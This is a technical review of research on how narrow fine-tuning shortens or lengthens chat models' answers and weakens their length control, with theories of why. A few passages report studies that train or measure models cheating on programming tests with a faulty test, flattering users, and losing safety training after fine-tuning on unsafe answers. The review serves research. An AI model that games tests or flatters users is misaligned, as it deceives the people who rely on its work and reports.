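Jo then gave the initial and fine-tuned models eight unrelated prompts, 100 times each. The fine-tuned model's replies were coherent but consistently shorter. About a third of its stories stopped before the end. When asked for a joke, the model regularly gave only the set-up, such as "Why did the scarecrow win an award?" The unfinished stories are clearer evidence of damage than the jokes, because a person telling a joke aloud might also pause after the set-up.

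Judging by the jokes, the loss seems narrower than the loss of creative ability Jo describes. The initial model told mostly one type of joke, while the fine-tuned model wrote more varied set-ups but then failed to continue them. Its stories, however, became more alike, and more of them were about a girl in a village.

Short training answers do not always shorten a model's other replies. In a second run, Jo trained another copy of the model on multiple-choice questions about political and social opinions, where each answer was a single letter, and saw no discernible difference in its free-form replies. The loss in that run covered only the letter, whereas the *Family Feud* run also trained the model to produce its end token. Jo considers this the likely reason for the *Family Feud* model's short replies.

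The *Family Feud* model scored higher on MMLU than the initial model, even though it left its stories unfinished. The model trained on letters scored lower, although its free-form replies had not visibly changed. Jo also scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the options, so these results support the view that such a test can miss changes in free-form answers. The results come from one very small model and eight prompts, and Jo judged the content of the replies by reading them, without a formal measure of quality.

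### Models tuned on trivia questions

Answers can also get shorter without getting worse. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, fine-tuned three chat models on factual questions to see whether their wrong answers would become easier to detect. They recorded answer lengths for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which ask for facts from memory, and on SQuAD, which supplies a passage that contains the answer. The table gives the average number of tokens per answer, with the standard deviation in brackets.

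| Dataset | Initial model | After LoRA | After training all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.1 (4.3) | 4.7 (1.6) | 4.0 (1.6) |
| NQ-Open | 11.9 (5.0) | 5.3 (1.8) | 4.4 (1.8) |
| SQuAD | 9.3 (4.7) | 6.0 (2.9) | 5.3 (3.1) |

The answers were already very short before fine-tuning because every prompt asked for a short phrase, but one pass through the training questions still cut their length by roughly a third to nearly two thirds. Full fine-tuning shortened them slightly more than LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters.

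Fine-tuning also made answers more uniform in length, while examples in the prompt did not have this effect on the two datasets that test memory. With ten sample questions and short answers in the prompt, the initial model's answers on NQ-Open still averaged 10.9 tokens, and the standard deviation of their length rose to 9.0.

These shorter answers were more accurate, by between 0.1 and 6.1 points, in the runs with LoRA and two related methods. On 1,805 NQ-Open questions, the initial Llama model gave 106 replies that did not attempt an answer, for instance by saying that it did not know. After LoRA it gave three. This change does no harm in a trivia contest, but it might matter to a user who relies on the model to admit ignorance.

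The test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so short answers were appropriate. The experiment shows how quickly a model picks up the length of its examples, but not whether the same model would then write a short letter, which makes the results of Shi and colleagues more worrying.

### A model that became wordier

Poddar and colleagues found that a verbose model's answers became longer relative to the reference answers after fine-tuning on short answers, which they had expected to be a simple way to make the model concise. They used LoRA to train Phi-3-mini, which gave some of the longest answers of the 12 models they had tested, on questions and answers from two datasets. People wrote Dolly's answers, which averaged 68 tokens, while GooAQ's came from Google's search results and averaged 27. After 100 passes through the data, the ratio of the model's answer length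 to the reference length had risen by 24% on Dolly and 26% on GooAQ.

This exception is surprising because the test questions came from the same two datasets as the training questions, where copying the length of the training examples should be easiest. Poddar and colleagues suggest that a small amount of fine-tuning may be too weak to override habits from pretraining. That is hard to reconcile with their 100 passes over the training data, since Shi and colleagues shortened answers drastically with one. LoRA doesn't obviously explain the result either, because when Shi and colleagues used it with matrices of the same rank, IFEval answers fell to about a fifth of their initial length.

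The model's behavior before fine-tuning looks more important. Phi-3-mini already averaged 1,445 tokens on Dolly and 1,334 on GooAQ, and much of this was irrelevant text. The software cut answers off at about 2,000 tokens. If the average lengths grew in line with the ratios, they reached about 1,800 and 1,700 tokens, so most answers ran close to the limit. The model was failing to stop both before and after the training, so it had no detailed answers of a suitable length for the training to shorten.

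Poddar and colleagues' second suggestion, that the model's stopping mechanism was not working properly after fine-tuning, is more consistent with this. Two details of the set-up could have contributed. The team trained the model on the tokens of the reference answers. If these did not include the end token, even 100 passes would have taught the model the answers but not where to stop, much as Jo's training on single letters did not change the length of other replies. The prompts also marked the question and the response with plain-text headings. If these headings replaced Phi-3's own chat template, the prompts lacked the model's usual turn markers.

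The results also depend on how length is measured. Shi and colleagues used the median, which a few extremely long answers hardly affect. Poddar and colleagues averaged the ratio of each answer's length to the length of its reference. If nine answers match their 30-token references and a tenth runs to 2,000 tokens, the average ratio is about 7.6, although the median is 1. The average can rise even while many answers get shorter. Phi-3-mini's averages were so high, though, that most of its answers must have been extremely long.

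The result shows that short training answers do not always produce short replies. It is much weaker evidence that a chat model's full answers survive narrow fine-tuning, because in Poddar and colleagues' setup Phi-3-mini was not giving full answers even before fine-tuning.

### How much of the loss belongs to RLHF

All of these experiments start from finished chat models, so they measure the loss of what the models learned from all of post-training, of which RLHF is at most one part. Shi and colleagues describe their three models only as instruction-tuned. SmolLM3 learned from preferences without a reward model, and the small Qwen3 models learned mostly by imitating larger ones, according to their developers.

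The other models have similar histories. *Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) reports that the chat versions of Phi-3 and Llama 3 were trained with SFT followed by DPO. Poddar and colleagues' model belongs to the Phi-3 family, and Llama 3 preceded the Llama-3.2 models that Jo and Hu and colleagues trained. None of these recipes is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, so "the style taught by RLHF" is shorthand for the style of models that learned from preferences by some method, in some cases only indirectly.

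Answers seem to be much shorter after narrow fine-tuning than after SFT alone. The SFT models that Singhal and colleagues started from wrote between 59 and 203 tokens on average, depending on the dataset. The fine-tuned models of Shi and colleagues gave a median of 20 words on IFEval, which is probably fewer than 30 tokens. The models and prompts were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the new training removed much of what SFT had taught, as well as undoing preference training. The failures on formats and required phrases fit this explanation, because models begin learning to follow instructions during SFT.

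Narrow fine-tuning could erode the helpful answer style even if RLHF has no special weakness. *Understanding Forgetting* argues that training in successive stages favours whichever objective comes last, and that preference training makes a model forget some of what it learned from SFT, despite the KL penalty. Narrow fine-tuning is a later stage, so on this view it would erode the effects of both SFT and preference training.

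To separate the effects of SFT and preference training, researchers would need to apply identical narrow fine-tuning to two versions of the same model, one saved after SFT and the other after preference training. Suitable pairs exist, such as the two versions of Tülu 3 whose answers Lambert compared, but none of the experiments described here uses one. *CapTrack* (2026) instead varies the new training, adapting instruction-tuned models to new fields with either SFT or DPO, with one pass through the data in each case. This comparison can show which kind of new training causes more forgetting, but not which part of the old training a model has forgotten.

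Suppose the SFT version of a model writes 150 words per answer on general requests and the preference-trained version writes 250. If the same narrow training cuts both to 20 words, the SFT version loses 130 words and the preference-trained version loses 230. Only the extra 100 words would count as length that preference training had added, since the SFT version lost 130 without any preference training. If the preference-trained version shrank only to 60 words, preference training would seem to have made its answers somewhat more resistant to shortening. Accuracy and instruction-following would need the same comparison, since SFT and preference training may have contributed to them in quite different proportions.

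## Experiments that vary the length of the training answers

When Shi and colleagues trained chat models on answers of about 30 tokens, the models' median reply to IFEval prompts fell from 190 words to 20. The training may have damaged the models' ability to write a full answer, or the models may have copied the length of the examples. Both would shorten replies after training on short answers, but training on long answers can distinguish them, because copying would then make replies longer.

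### Base models trained on the longest answers

Early evidence that models copy the length of their training answers comes from base models, which have no chat style to lose. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. They fine-tuned a second copy on only the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. On AlpacaEval, the second copy wrote about three times as much as the first. With Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, it wrote about twice as much.

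A thousand examples were therefore enough to set a model's default length, but the models did not simply match the length of their training answers. Zhao and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B on LIMA, a hand-picked set of 1,000 examples whose answers are more than twice as long as the longest Alpaca answers. On about 1,000 new instructions, this model's answers were similar in length to those of the model trained on the longest Alpaca answers. Many of LIMA's questions come from online forums and may call for longer answers, so the model could have learned to write at length only for such questions, but the team did not test this.

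The longer answers were also better. Human raters, told to ignore length, preferred the model trained on the longest answers to the one trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues then made the two models' answers about equally long by preventing the model trained on all of Alpaca from producing its end token before the 150th token. Two judge models still preferred the model trained on the longest answers, so training on long answers had evidently changed more than answer length.

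In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the longest answer a model will write on request. They trained the base model GLM-4-9B several times on a set of 180,000 chat examples, each time removing answers above a different length, and then asked for texts of up to 4,000 words.

| Longest training answer allowed | Share of examples kept | Longest output |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
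| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The last two training sets differ in only about 2% of their examples, yet the longest output doubled. A few long training answers seem to determine how long a model's answers can get when a user asks for more, though they can hardly change its typical answer length.

### Training GPT-4.1 with mismatched requests

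The most informative experiments on finished chat models are in Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh's *Research note on window shifting training*. They mainly used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and varied both the length of the training answers and the length requested in the training prompts.

They selected Alpaca instructions that can be answered at many lengths, which excluded requests such as one for a haiku. They put a short prefix before each instruction and had a model write the answers. The prefixes came in six groups, from short ("Respond briefly:") to very long ("As an expert, give an in-depth analysis of:"), with four wordings in each group. They used the answers from different prefixes to build training sets with different average answer lengths, normally with 500 examples each.

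Before training, they could replace or remove the prefix used to generate the answers, so a request for an exhaustive answer might be followed by a fairly concise one. After training, they tested the model with all six groups of prefixes and with no prefix.

Two ratios summarise each run:

$$G=\frac{\text{initial model's average length under the training prefix}}{\text{average length of the training answers}}$$

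$$C=\frac{\text{fine-tuned model's average length under the test prefix}}{\text{initial model's average length under the test prefix}}$$

$G$ measures the mismatch in the training data. It is above 1 when the training answers are shorter than the prompt would normally elicit, and below 1 when they are longer. $C$ is the relative length of the answers for one test prefix, so a value below 1 means they became shorter.

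Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh averaged the results over the test prefixes and plotted the logarithm of $C$ against the logarithm of $G$. The points lay close to a straight line with a slope of about −0.5, so $C$ varies roughly as $1/\sqrt{G}$. When the training answers were a quarter of the length the prompt would normally elicit, the model's outputs became about half as long.

Suppose the training answers average 100 words, and the training prefix normally elicits 400 words from GPT-4.1. Then $G$ is 4 and $C$ is about 0.5, so a test prompt that used to get 240 words now gets about 120. If the same 100-word answers follow a prefix that normally elicits 50 words, $G$ is 0.5 and $C$ is about 1.4, so the 240-word answer grows to about 340. With a prefix that normally elicits 100 words, the answer stays at about 240. (The example assumes that a perfect match leaves length unchanged.)

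The same training answers can make a model's replies shorter or longer depending on the requests that precede them, which is strong evidence against damage as the general explanation. This also rules out the simplest form of copying, in which the model adopts the average length of its examples. GPT-4.1 seems to have learned mainly how much more or less to write than it otherwise would have. The absolute length of the training answers had a smaller effect, with longer answers leading to longer outputs at the same $G$.

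A run without a training prefix supports this reading. The training answers came from requests for a "reasonably concise" response, which normally produce longer answers than requests for a short one. After this training, GPT-4.1's replies to requests for a short answer were 20% shorter than before. If the model had adopted the length of its examples, those replies would have become longer.

Fine-tuning lengthened replies to requests for short answers more easily than it shortened them, and the opposite was true for requests for long answers. This is probably partly because a very short answer has little left to cut. When the training answers were already much shorter than the training prompt would normally elicit, widening that gap barely affected the shortest replies.

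Training on fairly short answers cut the shortest replies by about a fifth, while training on long answers lengthened the longest replies by at most 5.7%. These figures don't show that shortening is easier in general, because the two training sets may not have been equally far from the model's usual answer length.

The pattern may also be specific to length. In a second experiment, Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh gave GPT-4.1 programming problems with visible tests, one of which was wrong, so only a dishonest solution could pass them all. Training on 100 honest solutions greatly reduced cheating, but the instruction given with them during training made little difference.

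### Results for four other models

Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh repeated the length experiment on four more models, using only the fairly short training answers. The table gives the slope for each model and how well the line fits. The last two columns show how much the length of replies to requests for a short answer changed after training without a prefix and after training with the prefix that produced the shortest replies. The figures for training without a prefix are calculated from two differences reported in the note.

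| Model | Slope | Fit ($R^2$) | No training prefix | Best training prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.47 | 0.98 | −20% | −19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.43 | 0.95 | −9% | −0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −0.43 | 0.97 | −7% | −16% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.42 | 0.90 | −24% | −0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.42 | 0.92 | −19% | +3% |

The slopes are very similar, even though the models differ widely in size and come from three developers. But with only one set of training answers, each of the four additional slopes is based on at most seven points, one for each kind of training prefix and one for training without a prefix.

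The last two columns vary much more. The best prefix beat training without one only for GPT-4.1 nano, though it should have done so for every model if a mismatched prefix simply made all replies shorter. With Llama-3.3-70B, every training prefix left the shortest replies slightly longer than before, while training without a prefix cut them by 19%. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh trained the Qwen and Llama models with LoRA on a different service. They suspect that poorly chosen settings explain much of the gap, but they did not test this. Another reason is that the mismatched training made models less responsive to requests about length.

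### Default length and control over length

Suppose a chat model writes 50, 100, 200 and 400 words in response to four instructions that ask for progressively longer answers. After one fine-tuning run it writes 25, 50, 100 and 200 words. After a different run it writes 80, 90, 100 and 105. Both fine-tuned models average about 94 words, half the original average, so relative length is the same for both. The first model has a shorter default but still writes much longer answers when asked, while the second has lost most of its ability to adjust answer length to the instruction.

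Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh measured this ability with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a model's average lengths across the test prefixes divided by their mean. In the example, it is about 0.7 for the initial model and for the model whose answers all halved in length, and about 0.1 for the model that lost control. For GPT-4.1, it was 0.81 before training. The table gives the values after training.

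| Prefix during training | Fairly short training answers | Long training answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Short | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Fairly short | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Medium | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Fairly long | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Long | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Very long | 0.29 | 0.58 |

Length control weakened most when the training answers contradicted the requested length. Training on fairly short answers to requests for very long ones lowered the coefficient to 0.29, and training on long answers to requests for short ones lowered it to 0.37. This is unsurprising, since each such example trains the model to ignore the requested length.

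Training without a prefix did not flatten the model's responses when the training answers were fairly short, and it lowered the coefficient only moderately when they were long. Using training answers of several lengths also reduced the loss of control.

The coefficient measures how widely a model's answer lengths vary, but not whether the model writes 100 words when asked for 100. The rise from 0.81 to 0.89 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 had become better at following instructions.

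Most narrow fine-tuning data contains questions and answers without requests about length, so it resembles training without a prefix. The results for GPT-4.1 suggest that such data mainly shifts the model's default answer length.

However, the slope underestimates how much answers shrank in the experiments of Shi and colleagues. If their models would have answered the training questions at their usual length of about 340 tokens, the 30-token training answers were about 11 times shorter. A slope of one half would then predict replies at about 30% of their original length, but on IFEval the median fell to 11%. Shi and colleagues used far more examples and much smaller models, either of which could explain the larger drop. The slope describes fairly light training and should not be treated as a general law.

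Training without length requests can also weaken control in the other direction. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has a setting for how much it reasons before answering. *$\pi^2$* (2026) fine-tuned the model on reasoning texts with a median length of 1,480 tokens. Its outputs became longer, especially at the low setting.

Developers can teach a model to follow length requests by training it on requests paired with answers of the requested length. *ControlMed* (2025) describes a medical model trained on short, medium and long versions of each piece of reasoning. A marker before each version indicates its length, and after training, a user can choose the length by supplying the corresponding marker.

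Fine-tuning can also give a model a default answer length that prompts barely change. No prompt that Zhao and colleagues tried changed the length of their Llama-2-7B models' answers. With Mistral-7B, asking for a given number of paragraphs lengthened the answers of models trained on ordinary Alpaca data, and asking for as few words as possible shortened those of the model trained on the longest answers. The training data was the same, so the difference must come from the base models or from how they responded to the training.

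### Shorter answers with and without a loss of accuracy

A chat model that copies the length of its training examples may still become less accurate. In *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained five small post-trained models on solutions of different lengths to the same maths problems. One set gave only the final answer, another had solutions written by people, and a third had concise solutions by GPT-4o.

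For a fourth set, each model wrote its own solutions. For each problem, it wrote 16 after seeing a few concise examples and 16 in its usual way, and the team kept the shortest correct one. The table gives average results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on the harder MATH-500.

| Training solutions | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
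| None (initial models) | 242 | 78.1% | 480 | 46.4% |
| Final answer only | 3 | 19.7% | 7 | 15.1% |
| Written by people | 128 | 65.7% | 244 | 33.9% |
| Written by GPT-4o | 156 | 76.4% | 400 | 40.4% |
| Model's own, shortest correct | 153 | 75.9% | 364 | 47.4% |

The models' answers closely matched the training answers in length. Models trained only on final answers almost entirely stopped showing their working. Their accuracy also fell sharply, as expected if models rely on the steps they write.

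Moderate shortening did much less harm. On MATH-500, models trained on their own solutions wrote less than those trained on GPT-4o's but were seven points more accurate. Some of the lost accuracy must therefore come from something other than brevity, perhaps from imitating unfamiliar ways of working. On GSM8K, however, training on GPT-4o's solutions worked just as well as training on the models' own.

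The models trained on their own solutions also still adjusted the length of their answers to the difficulty of the problem. They cut their answers by 20% to 40% on the easiest MATH-500 problems and by less on the hardest, so they had not learned one fixed length. However, Munkhbat and colleagues trained and tested on the same kinds of problem, so their results don't show how these models would answer unrelated requests.

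Training on shorter or longer answers can also have little effect on length. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) had a reasoning model write ten solutions to each of 1,000 questions, then trained copies of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on the shortest, the longest or a random solution to each question. On competition maths, the copy trained on random solutions used an average of 17,729 tokens of reasoning. The copy trained on the shortest solutions used 5.8% fewer, and the copy trained on the longest used 2.1% more. Accuracy was 57.9% with the shortest solutions, 56.3% with random ones and 56.0% with the longest.

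These shifts are small compared with how much solutions to the same problem can vary. When the same researchers sampled several solutions from two smaller reasoning models, the shortest were 41% and 52% shorter than random ones. A problem's difficulty probably limits how far training can shorten its solution. Several reasoning models in the study used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on hard questions as on easy ones.

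Long training answers can also spoil a chat model's style. The French company Mistral added long reasoning texts to the SFT data for the chat models in its small-model family, *Ministral 3* (2026). A larger share of these texts improved scores in science and maths, but it also made the models reflect excessively, talk to themselves and backtrack in their answers. The developers considered this unnatural for a general-purpose chat model.

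## Theories of why narrow training changes unrelated answers

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers shorter than it would have written also shortened its answers to other kinds of requests, and fine-tuning it on longer answers lengthened them. A theory of narrow fine-tuning has to explain why training on one kind of request affects other kinds at all, and why the change can go in either direction.

### How a training step reaches other prompts

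If a model gives the next token of a training answer a probability of 0.2, an SFT step raises that token's score with a strength of 0.8 and lowers every other token's score in proportion to its own probability. If the training data contains no letters or jokes, the loss doesn't measure how the model writes them. Shi and colleagues point out that the loss at one position affects the model's output in other contexts only through shared parameters.

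Ren and Sutherland worked out how large this indirect effect is. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives their formula for a single small step of training on a prompt $x$ with answer token $y$, and its effect on another prompt $x'$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot\mid x') \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathcal{G}$ is the error on the training example, such as the 0.8 above. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how much a parameter change that alters the scores on $x$ also alters the scores on $x'$, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. If $\mathcal{K}$ were zero for a question about enzymes and a request for a letter, training on the first would not change the model's answer to the second.

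In a chat model, narrow training is unlikely to have zero effect on unrelated answers. The training prompt and the unrelated prompt both end with the same marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model computes the first token of its answer at that marker. A change there also affects the rest of the answer, because every later token depends on the ones before it. For example, a letter that opens with "Please go" is more likely to be only one sentence long.

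### Why short answers teach a model to stop

SFT affects answer length mainly through the end token. *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026), which trains small medical models to be brief, explains why a developer can't just add the token count to the loss. The model predicts a fixed text during SFT, so changing its parameters slightly doesn't change the count, and the gradient is zero. The paper's method instead raises the probability of the end token after a chosen length.

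Each answer contains one end token, so that token's share of the answer's loss shrinks as the answer gets longer. Shi and colleagues averaged the loss within each answer before averaging across answers, which gives the end token a weight of 1/30 in a 30-token answer and 1/340 in a 340-token answer.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes the main alternative, which is to average the loss over all tokens in a batch. In a batch with one 30-token answer and one 340-token answer, each end token then has a weight of 1/370, or 0.3%. Averaging per answer gives the short answer's end token a weight of 1.7% and the long one's 0.15%. The choice makes little difference when all the answers are short, as in the experiments of Shi and colleagues, because end tokens then make up about 1/30 of the training tokens either way.

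Stergiadis, Belligoli and colleagues (2025) tested the importance of this weight directly in *Controlling Summarization Length Through EOS Token Weighting*. They trained Llama-2-7B to summarise news articles, using only reference summaries of up to 250 characters, and multiplied the end token's part of the loss by a factor $W$. With $W = 1$, which is ordinary SFT, 7.6% of the model's summaries were too long. The share fell to 1.8% with $W = 10$ and to zero with $W = 1{,}000$.

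Summary quality also fell as the weight rose. The score for overlap with the reference summaries dropped from 17.3 to 17.0 at $W = 10$ and to 12.2 at $W = 1{,}000$. Learning when to stop therefore competes with learning what to write, though a moderate weight lowered the score only slightly.

Stergiadis and colleagues note that in a one-sentence summary the full stop acts as a second, weaker end token. Most of the factual answers that Shi and colleagues used were probably about a sentence long, so their models may also have learned to end an answer after a full stop.

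### An illustrative model of answer length

A simplified example shows how these effects could combine. Suppose a chat model has the same chance $q$ of ending its answer at each token. Then $q$ is 1/340 if its answers average 340 tokens and 1/30 if they average 30.

In a training answer of $T$ tokens, the gradient on the end token's score is $q$ at each of the $T-1$ positions where the answer continues, and $q-1$ at the position where it ends. The average over the answer is

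$$\frac{(T-1)\,q+(q-1)}{T}=q-\frac{1}{T}$$

A negative value means that training raises the chance of stopping. For a model that starts at $q = 1/340$, a 30-token answer gives about −0.030, while no training answer, however long, gives more than +0.003. A 30-token answer therefore pushes about ten times harder towards stopping than a long one can push towards continuing, although the usual optimisers rescale gradients and may reduce this difference. The value is zero when $q = 1/T$, so training on 30-token answers brings the model's answers to 30 tokens on the training prompts.

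The effect on other prompts depends on how much of the change carries over. Log-odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, are the natural scale for measuring this, because a change in a token's score changes its log-odds by the same amount. On the training prompts, the log-odds of stopping rise by 2.46, from −5.83 to −3.37. If half of that shift carries over, the log-odds on other prompts rise to −4.60. The chance of stopping at each token is then about 1/100, so answers to those prompts average about 100 tokens, down from 340.

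More generally, if a share $s$ of the shift carries over, other answers shrink to roughly

$$\text{relative length}\approx\left(\frac{30}{340}\right)^{s}$$

With $s = 1/2$, relative length varies with the square root of the mismatch, which matches the slope of one half measured for GPT-4.1. This match isn't evidence for the theoretical model, because the model doesn't imply that $s$ should be one half.

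The formula gives a share of about 0.9 for IFEval, 0.7 for maths, and 0.3 for both the reasoning puzzles and the programming tasks when applied to the median lengths that Shi and colleagues reported. These figures are rough because the lengths are medians in words, while the model uses averages in tokens. The low values may also partly reflect a minimum length, since a working program can only be so short. Still, the figures suggest that the carry-over differs between kinds of request.

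The assumption of a constant chance of stopping is clearly wrong in detail. It implies that if answers average 100 tokens, about one in ten will stop within the first ten tokens, often mid-sentence. Real models also track how much they have written. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) compared networks trained with and without an end token, and found that those trained with one encoded the length of the text so far in their internal states. A fine-tuned model could therefore learn to stop after about 30 tokens, rather than learn a higher chance of stopping at every token.

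### Habits attached to shared chat markers

The share that carries over is a free parameter in this model. One explanation for its size, the Piggyback Hypothesis, is that the new habit attaches to features the training prompts have in common with all other prompts. The chat template's markers are the obvious candidates.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, provide evidence for this. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four habits: mentioning goblins, keeping mathematical reasoning short, flattering the user, and cheating on programming tests. Each run used one of 15 system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's message. They then tested all 120 models under other system prompts. A habit's "narrowness" was how often it appeared under the training prompt minus how often it appeared, on average, under the others, so rates of 90%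 and 30% gave 60 points.

Habits spread most when the training prompt put the model in a state close to its default, with no special system prompt. The team measured this closeness by running 10,000 web texts through the original model under each system prompt and comparing the average internal states at the last input token. Greater distance from the default correlated with narrower spread, at 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

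To find which token positions the goblin and cheating habits depended on, they also replaced a fine-tuned model's internal activations at chosen tokens with the original model's and checked whether the habit weakened. Habits that had spread widely depended more on the markers that open the assistant's turn, while those that had not spread depended more on the system prompt.

A further experiment changed the resemblance itself. The team first used unrelated web text to train a model to answer under a playful system prompt as it would by default, and then taught it a habit. This lowered the narrowness of flattery from 26.0 to 5.6 points and of cheating from 18.5 to about zero. The drop for goblins was smaller, from 61.9 to 51.3. Preparing the model to imitate another persona generally had a weaker effect.

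Narrow fine-tuning data usually comes with the default template and no distinctive system prompt, and habits spread most under these conditions. On this account, SmolLM3 learned to be terse after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the same marker precedes every letter it writes. The evidence is indirect because Zhao, Wu and colleagues changed the system prompt but kept the kind of request largely the same, whereas a request for a letter differs in subject from the biomedical questions. A direct test would teach the short answers under a distinctive system prompt and check whether letters written without it stay long.

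### Learning the format before the task

An older account focuses on the training answers. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, fine-tuned mT5, a pretrained 13-billion-parameter Google model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with "True" and "False" as the only possible answers. After 300 training steps, the model answered "True" or "False" to 90% of trivia questions, each of which came with a solved example in the prompt. After 500 steps, more than 99% of its English-to-German translations were one of these two words.

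One theory is format specialisation, in which the model learns the format of its training answers. "Format" here means everything the answers have in common, including their length, language, style and punctuation. Every example pushes the model towards these shared properties, while the content of the answers pushes it in different directions.

Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels in the dataset to check that the model learned the format first. The shuffled data could still teach a model to answer "True" or "False", but not when each was correct. At the start of training, the gradients from the real and shuffled data pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity near 1), so the early training was almost entirely about format. After 400 steps, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2.

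mT5 had never been through any training as an assistant, so a model can lose its flexibility on unrelated tasks without RLHF playing any part.

The simplest form of format specialisation implies that a model adopts the length of its training answers, which the GPT-4.1 experiments rule out. The mT5 and GPT-4.1 results are compatible if models quickly learn whatever change from their usual answers all the training examples require. In Wang and colleagues' data, that change was to write one of two words, and in the GPT-4.1 data it was to write shorter or longer answers than usual.

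### A changed guess about what the user wants

A pretrained model can continue a prompt in many ways, and Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed that fine-tuning changes which one it selects. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, summarise the proposal as saying that fine-tuning skews the model's implicit inference about the task rather than erasing its abilities.

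One way to write the idea is as a mixture over possible tasks $k$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_k P(k\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,k)$$

The model's answer depends on the weight it in effect gives to each task and on how it would carry out that task. Suppose that, for a general request, a chat model gives a weight of 2% to "state a fact briefly", which takes 30 tokens, and 98% to "help in full", which takes 340. Its answers average 334 tokens. If fine-tuning raises the first weight to 90%, the average falls to 61 tokens, although the model can still carry out both tasks as well as before.

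This version and the end-token model imply different spreads of answer lengths. A changed guess would produce a mix of very short answers and answers as long as before, while a general shift in the chance of stopping would shorten nearly all answers. A plot of all the lengths could distinguish the two, but an average or median can't.

Harmon and colleagues saw something like a wrong guess about the task in models further pretrained on code. When asked who had been president of the United States, such a model might answer and then add a program, which often contained the answer. Solved examples in the prompt reduced the problem, which suggests that the knowledge was still there but harder to bring out.

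The mT5 results are harder for this account to explain. Wang and colleagues did put a solved example in the prompt, which should have made the task clear, and the model still answered "True" or "False". Training for 300 steps on a single task may have made the new guess too strong for one example to overturn. But unless the account specifies how much evidence a prompt must supply, it could explain any result.

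### A return towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuning removes alignment because pretraining shapes the model much more strongly than alignment training does. They call this property elasticity. Their argument treats a language model as a text compressor. A token to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode, so a token with probability 50% takes one bit and one with probability 1% takes about 6.6. A model that predicts a dataset well therefore compresses it well.

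Ji and colleagues consider a model that compresses three datasets together: the pretraining text $D_1$, the much smaller alignment data $D_2$, and a small set of new data $D_3$. Each dataset counts in proportion to its size. As $D_3$ grows, the model compresses both of the older datasets less well, but not equally so. With $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ as normalised measures of how badly it compresses them, and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, they derive

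$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining text is a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens on the order of a thousand times faster. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end: the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

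The theorem assumes that the data follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few patterns are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the main theoretical limitation. A more serious problem with applying the theorem to narrow fine-tuning is that its model trains on all three datasets together. In practice, the loss no longer includes the pretraining text once fine-tuning begins, so nothing in the objective keeps the model fitted to that text.

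The team also ran two kinds of experiment. In one, they trained Llama models on an SFT dataset in three parts and saved a version after each part. They then trained earlier versions on answers written by later ones (forwards) and later versions on answers written by earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). They conclude that moving back towards pretraining is easier than moving away from it. But the two directions used different texts, so the lower loss could also come from text that is easier to predict.

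In the other experiment, they trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, and did the same with positive and negative film reviews. The more safe answers or positive reviews a model was trained on, the faster its score fell at first, before the fall slowed. Scores fell faster and levelled off more sharply in larger models and those with more pretraining. This fits elasticity, but the second round of training taught the opposite of the first, so the scores may have levelled off because the models had learned the new behaviour.

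Elasticity might help explain why post-training habits are lost so easily, but its main weakness is that it doesn't explain what replaces them. A base model might add further questions, while the fine-tuned SmolLM3 wrote one neat sentence and stopped. This matches the style of the new examples and doesn't resemble a return to pretraining.

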